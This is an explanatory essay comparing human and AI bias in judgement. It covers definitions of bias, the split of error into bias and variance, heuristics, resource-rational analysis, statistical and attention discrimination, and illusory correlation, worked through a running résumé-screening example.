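# Are AI Systems Less Biased Than Humans? Cognitive Shortcuts, Prejudice and Correction

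## What does it mean to call a person or a machine biased?

Bias is a tendency to judge in one direction. Psychologists have long studied two forms of it in people: errors from judging on a small part of the available information, and prejudice against social groups. Researchers now also apply the word to computer models that score job applicants, defendants, borrowers and patients, because those models learn from records of what people did and wrote. Whether the models are less biased than people depends first on what "bias" means, and the word has at least four meanings in ordinary use.

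Suppose an employer has 200 applications for one kind of job, 100 from women and 100 from men. A recruiter reads every résumé and marks it out of 100 for how well the applicant would do the work. A model marks the same résumés. Suppose also that everyone later learns the mark each applicant deserved, though employers can rarely find this out.

### Four senses of the word

Suppose the model marks every applicant six points too low. Statisticians call this bias, or systematic error, which means that the errors lean the same way on average across many judgements. It need not hurt anyone. If the employer interviews the 80 applicants with the highest marks, the error doesn't change who gets an interview.

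A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of reasoning. It often results from a shortcut that saves effort by using only part of the information. For example, the recruiter might mark each résumé against the one before it, so a middling applicant does badly after a brilliant one and well after a poor one. This breaks the standard that a mark should not depend on an applicant's place in the pile. But if the pile is in random order, the errors roughly cancel over 200 résumés and affect women and men alike, so the recruiter has a cognitive bias but no systematic error overall and no prejudice.

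Prejudice is a negative attitude to people because of the group they belong to. A recruiter can be prejudiced against immigrants and still assess them accurately, perhaps because the employer has removed names and birthplaces from the résumés. The word "attitude" doesn't fit models well, so the more useful term for them is social bias, which is a pattern of treating or describing social groups differently without good reason, whether by a person or a model. In *Varieties of Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) imagines a woman, Mary, whom three evaluators reject for graduate study in mathematics. The first has written books arguing that women are naturally worse at abstract thought. The second claims to believe in equality but finds Mary less suitable for reasons she could not defend. The third is a program trained on the careers of past students, and most of the successful ones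 were men. All three judge Mary unsuitable because she is a woman, but only the first would admit to a belief about women.

The remaining sense of bias concerns results. Suppose the model gives points for unbroken employment, and more of the women have taken time out to raise children. It passes 50 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women. This is adverse impact, a markedly lower selection rate for one group, whatever the intention or the inputs. It can occur even when the marks predict performance well. Whether the gap is unfair depends on whether unbroken employment matters for the job, which the pass rates don't show.

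A biased process can produce an unbiased outcome, and an unbiased process can produce a biased outcome. A review in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates the first case with a sample from a single city that happens to match the whole country. For the second, its author imagines asking ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of his philosophical work and getting one that exaggerates his importance. This example is weaker because a chatbot's answer depends on its training, and if the training text flatters philosophers, the process was not neutral to begin with.

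### Error, noise and accuracy

The statistician's sense has some simple mathematics behind it. Let *e* be the error in one mark, the mark given minus the mark deserved, and let *b* be the average of *e* over the pile. Then *b* is the systematic error, and the average of (*e* − *b*)² is the variance, a measure of how widely the errors scatter. Since *e* = *b* + (*e* − *b*), squaring gives *b*² + 2*b*(*e* − *b*) + (*e* − *b*)². The middle term averages to zero, which leaves:

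mean squared error = (systematic error)² + variance

Suppose human raters have an average error of 0 points with a standard deviation of 10, while a model has an average error of −6 with a standard deviation of 2. The mean squared error is 0² + 10² = 100 for the humans and (−6)² + 2² = 40 for the model. Taking square roots gives a typical error of 10 points for the humans and about 6.3 for the model. The model is more accurate, even though it is more biased in the sense that its average error is further from zero.

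The two parts of the error also need different corrections. Noise is unwanted scatter in judgements of the same or equivalent cases, as when one résumé gets 72 before lunch and 58 after it. Averaging reduces it. If all the human scatter is noise and three raters work independently, the variance of their average mark is 100/3, or about 33, which is lower than the model's 40. Averaging three runs of the model would not reduce the 36 that comes from the missing six points, but an employer who knew about those points could add them back and bring the model's error down to 4.

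An average error of zero can also hide social bias. If the human raters mark men five points too high and women five points too low, with a variance of 75 inside each group, the average error across all the résumés is still 0 and the variance is still 75 + 25 = 100, as before. A quarter of the apparent scatter is then social bias. An investigator must compute the errors for each group to find that bias, and must have people mark the same résumé more than once to isolate the noise.

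### Why every learner needs some bias

Suppose a model is trained on the records of four past employees. Two had a degree and experience and did well, while the other two had neither and did badly. A new applicant has a degree but no experience. Four rules fit the records: a degree is what counts, experience is what counts, either is enough, or both are necessary. Two of these rules accept the applicant and two reject them, and nothing in the records favours one pair over the other.

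More data does not solve this problem. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each applicant make 1,048,576 possible combinations, so even 10,000 past employees leave more than a million combinations that no one has seen, and either answer for each of these is consistent with the record. A learner therefore needs a preference of its own, such as one for simple rules or for treating similar applicants similarly. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this "bias". His definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote in their survey of the field, covers any basis for choosing one generalisation over another apart from consistency with the examples. It is now usually called inductive bias. People have it too. Johnson notes that they see a shaded flat circle as a bump or a hollow because their vision relies on the assumption that light comes from above.

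A system with no bias could therefore predict nothing about a new case, so the practical question is which biases are objectionable. In *The Importance of Being Partial*, the philosopher Louise Antony (2022) discusses what she calls the bias paradox. Feminist critics had argued that no inquirer can be impartial and that impartiality is a false ideal, which seems to leave them no ground for objecting to the partiality of men. Antony answers that good and bad biases can come from the same mental dispositions and differ in the environment where they operate. A bent coin is harmless in a magician's act, but using it in a bet with people who think it fair is cheating. Likewise, a rule that rewards unbroken employment would do women no special harm in a society where fathers took as much leave as mothers. Antony concludes that the fault lies in the environment, not in the bias. That conclusion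 seems hasty in the employer's case, since an employer can quickly drop a scoring rule but cannot reorganise child care.

In his 2022 book *Bias*, Thomas Kelly argues that an objectionable bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, and that many such norms require treating like cases alike. This explains why a referee who favours one team is biased, while one who makes random mistakes is merely bad at the job. It also explains many disagreements about bias, since people who accept different norms will call different things biased.

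Kelly's account has trouble with errors that are systematic but affect everyone equally. A critical review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who always penalises the attacker for a certain collision when the rules blame the defender, and who does so to both teams equally. Kelly's account counts him as biased because he departs from the rules systematically, but most people would call him incompetent. Similarly, the model that takes six points off everybody departs from the norm of accuracy but follows the norm of treating like cases alike. Kelly defends his account as a sharpened concept for theoretical use and does not claim that it matches every use of the word.

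Philosophers still disagree about the neutral sense. Johnson treats bias as whatever leads a reasoner from evidence that fits several conclusions to just one of them, so bias is not good or bad in itself. Kelly (2025), in *In Defense of Bias*, replies that many standard cases do not fit that description. For example, a recruiter might reject a woman despite conclusive evidence of her ability, and that evidence does not fit several conclusions. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, objects to positing a non-pejorative sense at all. Whichever side is right, Kelly's account is useful for comparing people with machines because, under it, anyone who calls a person or model biased has to say which norm that person or model departs from.

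### How the two kinds of model learn

A prediction algorithm, one of the two kinds of model discussed here, outputs a score for one defined outcome, such as whether a new employee will stay for two years. Its developers gather past cases in which they know both the facts about each person and the outcome. They choose a type of formula that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the facts into a prediction. A training program compares the predictions with the recorded outcomes and repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the total error. The developers then test the formula on cases they kept back, to see whether it works for people whose cases were not used in training. After that the weights usually stay fixed, so the same input always gets the same score.

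The result depends heavily on which outcome the developers choose to predict. The same software can produce a formula that predicts who performed well or one that predicts whom past managers hired. The records may also be lopsided. Johnson's imaginary program learned only from students whom earlier committees had admitted, so it had no data on how the rejected applicants would have done.

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, which its developers collect and cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model is again a formula with weights, often many billions of them. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model that can continue almost any text. Developers then train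 it further to follow instructions. People write sample answers and choose between competing ones, and the program adjusts the weights to make the answers they preferred more probable. Developers also reward the model for solving tasks that software can check.

A recruiter can paste a résumé into a language model and ask for a mark out of 100. The mark may be sensible, but the model's training ordinarily didn't tie a mark of 74 to how anyone performed in that job. Language models also have noise as well as bias. The software usually picks each token partly by chance, so the same résumé can get 74 now and 70 a minute later.

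In a 2020 opinion piece, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos described decisions passing from biased humans to algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias". He argued that formulas containing no information about race or gender can no more be racist than *y* = *ax* + *b* can. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made*, answered that if *x* is biased, then *ax* + *b* is biased too. For example, if *x* is a supervisor's rating that runs five points too low for women, and the formula is 2*x* + 10, a woman who deserves a rating of 60 gets 55. Her score is then 120 instead of 130, so the formula has doubled the bias from five points to ten even though the arithmetic is correct.

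Domingos is right if "bias" means prejudice, since a formula cannot dislike anyone. In the other senses his claim fails. A formula can err in one direction, it can pass far fewer women than men, and it could not have learned anything without an inductive bias. One reader of Gelman's post traced the confusion to the word "algorithm", which can mean the general training procedure or the trained model it produces. The procedure may be neutral between social groups even when a model trained on a particular set of records is not. Gelman does concede to Domingos that an attempt to remove bias can make matters worse, because a correction needs an estimate of the bias, people seldom know its size, and it can change from one setting to another.

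### Two ways to measure

Most of the evidence on social bias comes from two measurements. One is the paired test, in which researchers compare responses to cases that are identical except for one attribute. They might send out 1,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in the name at the top, and count the invitations. If one set of names gets 300 and the other gets 250, the name accounts for the difference of five percentage points, because nothing else differed. A recruiter who sees both versions will notice, so researchers often send them to different employers and learn about the average employer rather than any one person. With a model, they can submit both versions in separate sessions as often as they like. In either case the test has limits. A name can suggest social class as well as ethnicity, and changing the name doesn't reveal a rule that disadvantages a group by penalizing career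 gaps.

The other measurement is the ratio of selection rates. In the employer's pile, the women's rate is 30% and the men's is 50%, a ratio of 0.6. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law on job discrimination. Under its guidelines (EEOC, 1978), federal agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the model had passed 42 women, the ratio would have been 0.84, which agencies would not normally regard as evidence of adverse impact.

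The threshold is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if it rests on few people. For example, if an employer hires two of four men and one of four women, the ratio is 0.5, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. Even when the ratio is low, the employer can defend the procedure by validating it, such as by showing with data that it predicts job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the guidelines call for the one with less adverse impact.

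The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the agency planned a final rule rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines, projected to take effect in January 2027. By October the White House was reviewing the proposal, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Researchers can still compute the ratio even if those parts are rescinded.

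The two measurements can produce opposite results for the same applications. The model that rewards unbroken employment would pass a paired test on names, since it ignores names, but fail the four-fifths test with a ratio of 0.6. A recruiter who takes five points off every woman would select men and women at nearly equal rates if the women who applied were about five points stronger than the men, and only the paired test would detect the penalty.

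## Why do people filter information, and when does a shortcut serve them well?

A recruiter who spends four hours on 200 résumés has 72 seconds for each, so she will skip most of what is on the page, as anyone would. Researchers disagree about whether such skipping is a defect of the mind or a sensible use of it. This disagreement matters when we compare people with machines, because a model can process every line.

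### Bounded rationality

Economists used to assume that people know all their options, can rank all the outcomes and can calculate which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence that people make these calculations in choices that are at all complex. He wanted a theory of rational behaviour that fitted the information and computing power people actually have. This approach became known as bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers many accounts of effective behaviour that don't assume perfect rationality.

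In Simon's model, a person looks for an option that is good enough. Suppose someone is selling a house, offers arrive one at a time, and she must answer each before she sees the next. To set the best asking price, she would need to know the probability of every offer on every later day. Instead, she starts high and adjusts her price as offers come in, until one meets it. Simon also tried the idea on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ variations, but he had to examine fewer than 100 because he looked for a clearly good move rather than the best one.

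People have limited time, attention and memory, so they have to leave information out. Information filtering means selecting, sampling or cutting short the information they use to make a judgement.

### Selection

Much of the filtering happens through attention. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) describe a model by the economist Xavier Gabaix in which a person attends to a variable only if it varies a lot, affects how well a decision turns out and is easy to check. The person assumes a default value for everything else. A recruiter who behaved this way would read the last job title and assume the references were ordinary.

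Expectations also affect what people look for. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each one fitted. Students tended to test triples they expected to fit. One who suspected "numbers rising by two" would typically try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and be told that both fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake. Only six students named the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Lieder and Griffiths cite models in which this habit works better in everyday settings than in laboratory puzzles. When few things fit a rule, for example, testing cases one expects to fit is often the quickest way to learn something.

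People can also misread evidence that is in front of them. Loren and Jean Chapman showed untrained judges clinical test material, such as drawings, together with the diagnoses of imaginary patients. The judges greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, and such errors persisted even when the true correlation was negative. The judges may have been more likely to notice the pairs they expected, but Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, explain the result by memory. Suspicion brings eyes to mind, so people think the two appeared together often.

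### Sampling

People often estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. They might judge the local divorce rate by thinking of divorced acquaintances, for example. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people judge how common something is by how easily they recall examples. They played recorded lists of 39 names, read out at one every two seconds. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. The famous names were women on some lists and men on others, so that any effect would come from fame rather than sex. People who tried to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 people judged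 whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A difference of one name is hard to detect, but only about half would have been wrong if they had guessed.

A sample can also be skewed before memory plays any part. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler has argued that people often summarise the cases they meet quite accurately but go wrong because they don't allow for how those cases reached them. Suppose a hotel manager reads 50 letters of complaint and correctly counts 30 about noise. If she concludes that noise bothers 60% of her guests, she overlooks the fact that her sample contains only people who were annoyed enough to write. Better record-keeping would correct the error in the famous-names experiment but not this one, because her count was already accurate.

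### Snap judgement

People judge faces quickly. In 2006 the psychologists Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of strangers for a tenth of a second, half a second or a full second, and asked them to judge traits such as trustworthiness and competence. Judgements made after a tenth of a second agreed closely with those that other people made without a time limit, and longer looks mainly made people more confident in their judgements. This agreement does not show whether the people who looked trustworthy actually were.

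Anchoring is another way of stopping early, in which an estimate stays too close to the number it started from. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group of 87 saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median estimate was 2,250. Another group of 114 saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median was 512. The answer is 40,320. Working from the left, the first group soon passes 300, while the second has reached only 24 after four numbers, and both then extrapolate too little. Because the time limit forced everyone to stop early, the experiment shows how an unfinished calculation skews an estimate, but not whether people would choose to leave it unfinished. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) reports that even a plainly irrelevant number, from a spun wheel of fortune, pulled people's estimates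 towards it.

Experts sometimes perform better when they have to act quickly. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) cites experiments in which expert golfers putted better with three seconds than with unlimited time, while novices did not. Experienced handball players also made better decisions when they had less time. Quick judgement may serve a recruiter less well, because she rarely learns how the people she turned down would have done, whereas an expert golfer has seen the results of thousands of putts.

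### What is another moment's thought worth?

Suppose the recruiter has to decide which of two applicants is stronger, and does so by recalling past employees who resemble them. Each case she recalls points to the right applicant with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If she relies on one case she is right 70% of the time. If she recalls three and goes with the majority, she is right when all three point the right way or exactly two do:

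0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Recalling three cases instead of one raises her accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. Suppose that recalling a case takes one second and recording a decision takes five. With one case she makes 600 decisions an hour and gets 420 right. With three she makes 450 and gets about 353 right. If only right decisions count, the quicker method is better, even though each decision is less likely to be right. But if each wrong decision cancels out a right one, the slower method is better, because it scores about 353 − 97 = 256 and the quicker one scores 420 − 180 = 240.

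This is a small case of what Lieder and Griffiths call resource-rational analysis. It ranks mental shortcuts by

expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

A researcher who uses the method states the problem a person faces, then lists the available mental operations and how much time and effort each one takes. The researcher derives the best shortcut from these, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two differ. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have already supplied most of the shortcuts, and they do not assume that people calculate them in their heads.

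Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) used this reasoning in *One and Done* to ask how many possibilities a person should imagine before choosing. In their model, the outcome stays uncertain however much one thinks, as with a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who knew the coin's bias would always call heads and be right 70% of the time. Someone who imagines a single toss and goes with it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. With three imagined tosses, most come up heads 78.4% of the time, so someone who goes with the majority is right about 61% of the time. This is close to the case where extra samples help most. They help less when the coin is nearly fair, because either call is about as likely to be right, or when it is very bent, because one sample usually gives the better call.

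Taking one sample was the best policy on average across all such coins if a wrong choice lost as much as a right one gained and acting took less than ten times as long as imagining a sample. Lieder and Griffiths put the limit at three times in their summary of this work. By either figure, a person who makes many small decisions should often think very little about each.

There is some evidence that people think more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues used people's choices in 25 experiments on repeated guessing to estimate how many samples they were using. The correlation with the money at stake was 0.61, though the experiments differed in other ways too, so the stakes may not explain all of it. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Researchers could also make almost any behaviour look optimal if they can revise their assumptions about the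 effort of thinking after seeing the data. The approach is more convincing when it predicts something new, and it has done so at least once. A computer search for the best way to choose among bets produced an unfamiliar shortcut, which is to look only at what each bet pays in the most probable outcome and take the first that pays enough. A later experiment found people using it on the kind of problem where it works best.

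Thinking of only a few possibilities is dangerous when a rare one is disastrous. In Russian roulette, five of the six chambers are empty, so a player who imagines three spins will imagine three harmless ones 58% of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest giving extreme outcomes more attention than their probability alone would warrant. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops a similar idea and treats the availability bias as a possibly rational use of limited time. However, people who think readily of plane crashes may be too afraid to fly.

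### Are shortcuts errors?

Kahneman and Tversky measured judgements against logic and probability theory. Probability theory often doesn't determine how likely an event is, but it does limit which judgements are consistent with each other (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). If rain is more likely than snow, then "no rain" must be less likely than "no snow". An investigator can therefore find an error by asking the same question in two forms, even without knowing the true probabilities.

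One of Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 puzzles used a diagram with six rows, each containing five Xs and one O. A path takes one symbol from each row, and people had to judge whether more paths contain six Xs or five Xs and one O. About 40% of paths have five Xs and one O, and about 33% have six Xs, but only 13 of 73 people answered correctly. Other people got the same problem as a card game, with six players each drawing a card from a deck that was five-sixths X, and 71 of 82 got it right. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people given the diagram traced paths, which is easiest along the Xs, while those given the card game reached the right answer by a different shortcut, picking the result that most resembled the deck.

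Their best-known example, from 1981, concerned a disease expected to kill 600 people. When people could either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, 78% chose the gamble. This is a framing effect, in which the description changes the decision though the outcomes are the same. Rebecca Brown, writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, responds that descriptions often carry information. A doctor who talks about the chance of survival may be hinting that surgery is a good idea, and it is reasonable for a patient to take the hint. That defence works for a consultation, but less well for a printed puzzle, where no doctor is giving advice.

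Gigerenzer and Brighton also object that Kahneman and Tversky's labels are too vague to test. Psychologists have used "representativeness", or judging by resemblance, to explain both why gamblers expect a run of reds to end and why basketball fans expect a scoring run to continue. They also object to particular experiments, such as a 1973 study in which 105 of 152 people thought that most of the letters K, L, N, R and V were more common at the start of English words than in third place. All five are more common in third place, but most consonants are more common at the start, and a later study with a wider set of letters found that people's estimates roughly followed the true frequencies. This criticism does not affect the famous-names experiment, which measured recall directly.

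Their main argument is that ignoring information can make predictions better. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger, using yes-or-no clues such as whether the city has a team in the top football league. A rule called take-the-best has three steps:

1. Go through the clues in order of validity, which is the share of cases where a clue gives the right answer when it gives any answer at all.
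2. Stop at the first clue that is true of one city and false of the other.
3. Choose the city for which it is true, and ignore everything else.

Researchers compared this rule, called take-the-best, with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. They used 20 prediction problems, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Both methods learned from some of the data and predicted the rest. Regression used 7.7 clues on average and fitted the data it had learned from more closely, but take-the-best predicted the new cases more accurately using only 2.4. Experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to do five to ten percentage points worse than regression.

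Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this with the same division of error into squared bias and variance that applied to the marks for résumés. Here, variance is how much the learned rule would change if it had been learned from a different set of cases. Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 40/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases, and a flexible rule has no bias and a variance of 200/*n*. With 10 cases, the simple rule's error is 9 + 4 = 13 and the flexible rule's is 20. With 100 cases, the errors are 9.4 and 2. The flexible rule fits accidents of a small sample, so it needs more data before its lack of bias outweighs its higher variance. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, also found that a few training examples were enough for simple rules to make substantial progress.

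The simple rule does not always predict best. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with uncorrelated clues in which take-the-best had no bias but was still less accurate than a version that took into account how the clues depended on each other. Simplicity helps a prediction algorithm trained on 100,000 past cases less than it helps a manager who remembers 12.

Each side is right about a different kind of question. Kahneman and Tversky are right to speak of errors when the information given settles the answer, as in the puzzle about paths, or when someone answers one question in two incompatible ways. Variance does not excuse miscounting a list of names, for example. Gigerenzer and Brighton are right that using all the information can make predictions worse when someone has to predict an uncertain outcome from a few unreliable cases, and a person whose beliefs are consistent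 can still be wrong about which city is larger. Philosophers also disagree about whether mental limits should lower the standard of rationality or merely explain why people fall short of it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* sets out. That question matters less to an employer choosing between a recruiter and a model, because a mistake that leads to rejecting the better applicant has the same result whether or not it is excusable.

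### When a good shortcut fails

A shortcut that relies on a few cases works well only if those cases come from a fair source. *Availability*, an online essay from Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study in which people thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, and that murder was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as murder. The essay suggests that people hear more about murders. Thinking harder about cases from a slanted source does not help. If each case points the right way only 30% of the time, relying on one case gives the right answer 30% of the time, and following the majority of three cases gives it 21.6% of the time.

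A rule can also stop working if circumstances change after someone has learned it. Experienced retail managers often assume that a customer who has bought nothing for nine months will not return, and Gigerenzer and Brighton report that this rule identified inactive customers better than a more complex statistical model. If the shop switched to selling winter coats, the rule would misclassify loyal customers as lost every autumn. The managers might not notice, because they would stop sending offers to the customers whose purchases could have revealed the mistake.

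Finally, the person who saves effort by using a shortcut may not be the one harmed by its mistakes. Recalling one case worked best for the recruiter when only right decisions counted, but recalling three worked best when wrong decisions counted too. If nobody holds her mistakes against her, the quick method is the rational choice for her, even if it relies on a stereotype. It picks the weaker applicant in 30 of every 100 decisions instead of about 22, and the eight or so extra mistakes harm the applicants she turned down.

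## How does filtering information turn into prejudice?

A recruiter who skims a résumé may fill the gaps with what she believes about people like the applicant, and her haste then harms some groups more than others. Social psychologists once blamed prejudice on the warped beliefs of unpleasant individuals, but as Banaji (2000) describes, they came to see it as a product of ordinary memory, attention and categorisation. That view explains a good deal, since filtering can widen the gap between groups and even create false beliefs about them. But people can also discriminate when they have all the facts.

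### Judging by the group average

Statistical discrimination means judging an individual partly by the believed average of his or her group. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace the idea to papers by the economists Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973. In Phelps's model, an employer cannot see how good an applicant is. She sees only the applicant's group and a noisy signal, such as the mark the résumé seems to deserve. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, her best estimate is:

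estimated quality = (1 − *w*) × group average + *w* × individual signal

The weight *w* is the variance of quality within the group, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. It ranges from 0, when the signal is pure noise and she can only guess the group average, to 1, when the signal is perfect and the group average doesn't affect her estimate. Suppose the variance of quality is 100. If she reads carefully and the noise has a variance of 25, *w* is 100/125, or 0.8. If she skims and the noise has a variance of 233, *w* is about 0.3.

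Now suppose the employer believes that applicants from group A deserve 60 on average and those from group B deserve 50. One applicant from each group sends a résumé that looks like a 70.

| | Applicant from group A | Applicant from group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader (*w* = 0.8) | 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 70 = 68 | 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66 | 2 |
| Hurried reader (*w* = 0.3) | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 = 63 | 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 70 = 56 | 7 |

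The employer's beliefs are the same in both rows. When the employer rushes, the applicant from group A loses five points and the applicant from group B loses ten, so the gap between them grows from two points to seven.

A gap can appear even if the employer believes the groups are equally good. Suppose both average 55, but she uses a *w* of 0.8 for group A's résumés and 0.3 for group B's, perhaps because she doesn't know the schools and firms that group B's applicants mention. A résumé that looks like a 70 then gets an estimate of 67 in group A and 59.5 in group B. One that looks like a 40 gets 43 in group A and 50.5 in group B, so the lower *w* helps weak applicants from group B as much as it hurts strong ones. But the gains don't offset the losses if jobs are scarce, because only applicants with the highest estimates are hired. Fang and Moro describe a model by Bradford Cornell and Ivo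 Welch in which the probability that every post goes to the group employers can read more easily approaches one as the number of applicants per post grows.

### Choosing how much to read

In Phelps's model, the employer's information is fixed. A real employer decides how much to read, and she usually sees the name first. *Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2014) models what she would do if reading took effort and she wanted to spend it where it was most likely to change her decision.

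Suppose she interviews only applicants she rates at 65 or higher. Before she reads any résumés, she rates group A applicants at 60 and group B applicants at 50. Reading a résumé is more likely to raise a group A applicant's rating to 65, so she reads group A's résumés more carefully. If she gives them a *w* of 0.8 and group B's a *w* of 0.3, she rates the two applicants whose résumés look like a 70 at 68 and 56. The gap is now 12 points, and she rejects a group B applicant whom she would have rated at 66 and interviewed if she had read the résumé as carefully.

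The opposite is true for a landlord who accepts most applicants. If the bar is 45, both groups start above it but group B is closer, so reading about a group B applicant is more likely to change the decision, this time to a refusal. The model therefore predicts that employers will read less about applicants from a group they think worse of, and that landlords will read more.

To test this, Bartoš and colleagues sent emails from invented applicants to people who had advertised flats or jobs. They varied the applicant's name and recorded who clicked on a link in the email to a personal page or résumé. They answered 1,800 advertisements for flats and 274 for jobs in the Czech Republic, and 745 for jobs in Germany.

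| Market | What the researchers recorded | Majority name | Minority name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech flats | Landlord opened the applicant's page | 33% | 41% |
| Czech jobs | Employer opened the résumé | 63% | 47% (Asian), 66% (Roma) |
| German jobs | Employer clicked on the résumé link | 81% | 75% (Turkish) |
| German jobs | Employer wrote back to ask for the résumé again | 31% | 19% (Turkish) |

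In the German experiment the link led to an error message, so an employer who wanted the résumé had to write to ask for it. The gap in these requests was larger than the gap in clicks. German employers also read less about applicants of any background who mentioned having looked for work for 18 months. This suggests that employers were saving effort on anyone who looked unpromising, as the model predicts.

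The contrast between flats and jobs is the best evidence for the model, since people who merely found minorities unpleasant to think about would presumably read less about them in both markets. Curiosity about unfamiliar people doesn't explain the contrast well either, because the item that landlords opened more often for minority applicants was occupation, which bears on whether a tenant can pay. But landlords and employers differ in more than how many applicants they accept, and those other differences might also explain the contrast. The Czech employers' treatment of Roma applicants doesn't fit the model. Employers opened Roma applicants' résumés as often as majority applicants' but invited fewer Roma applicants to interview (8% against 14%), though the groups in that experiment were small.

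The landlords' extra reading also seems to have helped minority applicants, although Bartoš and colleagues class renting as a market where closer reading hurts them. When the email gave only a name, landlords invited 78% of majority applicants and 41% of minority applicants. When it also had a link, the figures were 72% and 49%, so the gap fell from 37 points to 23. A better reading is that the landlords' threshold for an invitation lay between the two groups, and that the typical minority applicant started just below it and could gain from a closer look. The model allows for this case and predicts that the choice of what to read will then reduce discrimination.

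### Stereotypes as a way to save effort

Stereotypes may free attention for other tasks. In *Stereotypes as energy-saving devices*, Macrae, Milne and Bodenhausen (1994) asked people to form impressions of strangers from lists of traits while a recording played facts about Indonesia. Those who also saw a label for each stranger, such as "doctor" or "skinhead", did better in a later test on the recording. The labels had the same effect when they flashed up too briefly for people to notice them, so the benefit did not depend on a deliberate decision to stereotype.

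These experiments may not be reliable. *Do Stereotypes Simplify Cognitive Processing?* (Henesy, 2021) repeated the first one with similar materials and found that the labels did not affect performance on the other task. One undergraduate thesis doesn't settle the question, but data on employers' clicks are now better evidence that stereotypes save mental effort than results from this laboratory method.

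### Where false beliefs come from

So far we have assumed that the employer believes group B averages 50. Filtering can also help create such a belief when it is false.

In 1976 the psychologists David Hamilton and Robert Gifford had people read about the members of two invented groups, each of whom had done one good or bad thing. The larger group had 26 members and the smaller had 13, according to Psychology Rocks' *Year 12 Psychology* (2018), and both had nine good acts for every four bad ones. Readers thought worse of the smaller group and blamed it for more of the bad acts than its members had done. Psychologists call this an illusory correlation, a perceived link between unrelated things.

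Hamilton and Gifford argued that rare things stand out, and that a bad act by a member of the smaller group is rare in two ways. In a second experiment, they made good acts rarer than bad ones, and readers favoured the smaller group, so dislike of small groups can't explain the effect. Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) found that the effect was stronger in people with less working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind) and in people who had to do another mental task at the same time. It also arose when people couldn't see which group went with which kind of act. These people may have reasoned that because most people belonged to the larger group and most acts were good, the two went together.

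Incomplete learning could produce the same error. Suppose readers start by assuming that half of any group's acts are good, and give this assumption as much weight as ten acts they have read about. They will estimate that (18 + 5)/(26 + 10), or 64%, of the larger group's acts are good, but only (9 + 5)/(13 + 10), or 61%, of the smaller group's. If they read about ten times as many acts in the same proportions, the difference nearly vanishes, with estimates of 68.5% and 67.9%. *Making the illusory correlation effect appear and then disappear* (Murphy, Schmeer and colleagues, 2010) reports the pattern its title describes and attributes it to increased learning.

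Jerker Denrell argued in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) that more learning will not correct people's prejudice against a group they avoid. People tend to keep meeting those they like and avoid those they don't, so they soon find out when a good first impression was wrong but miss the evidence that would correct a bad one.

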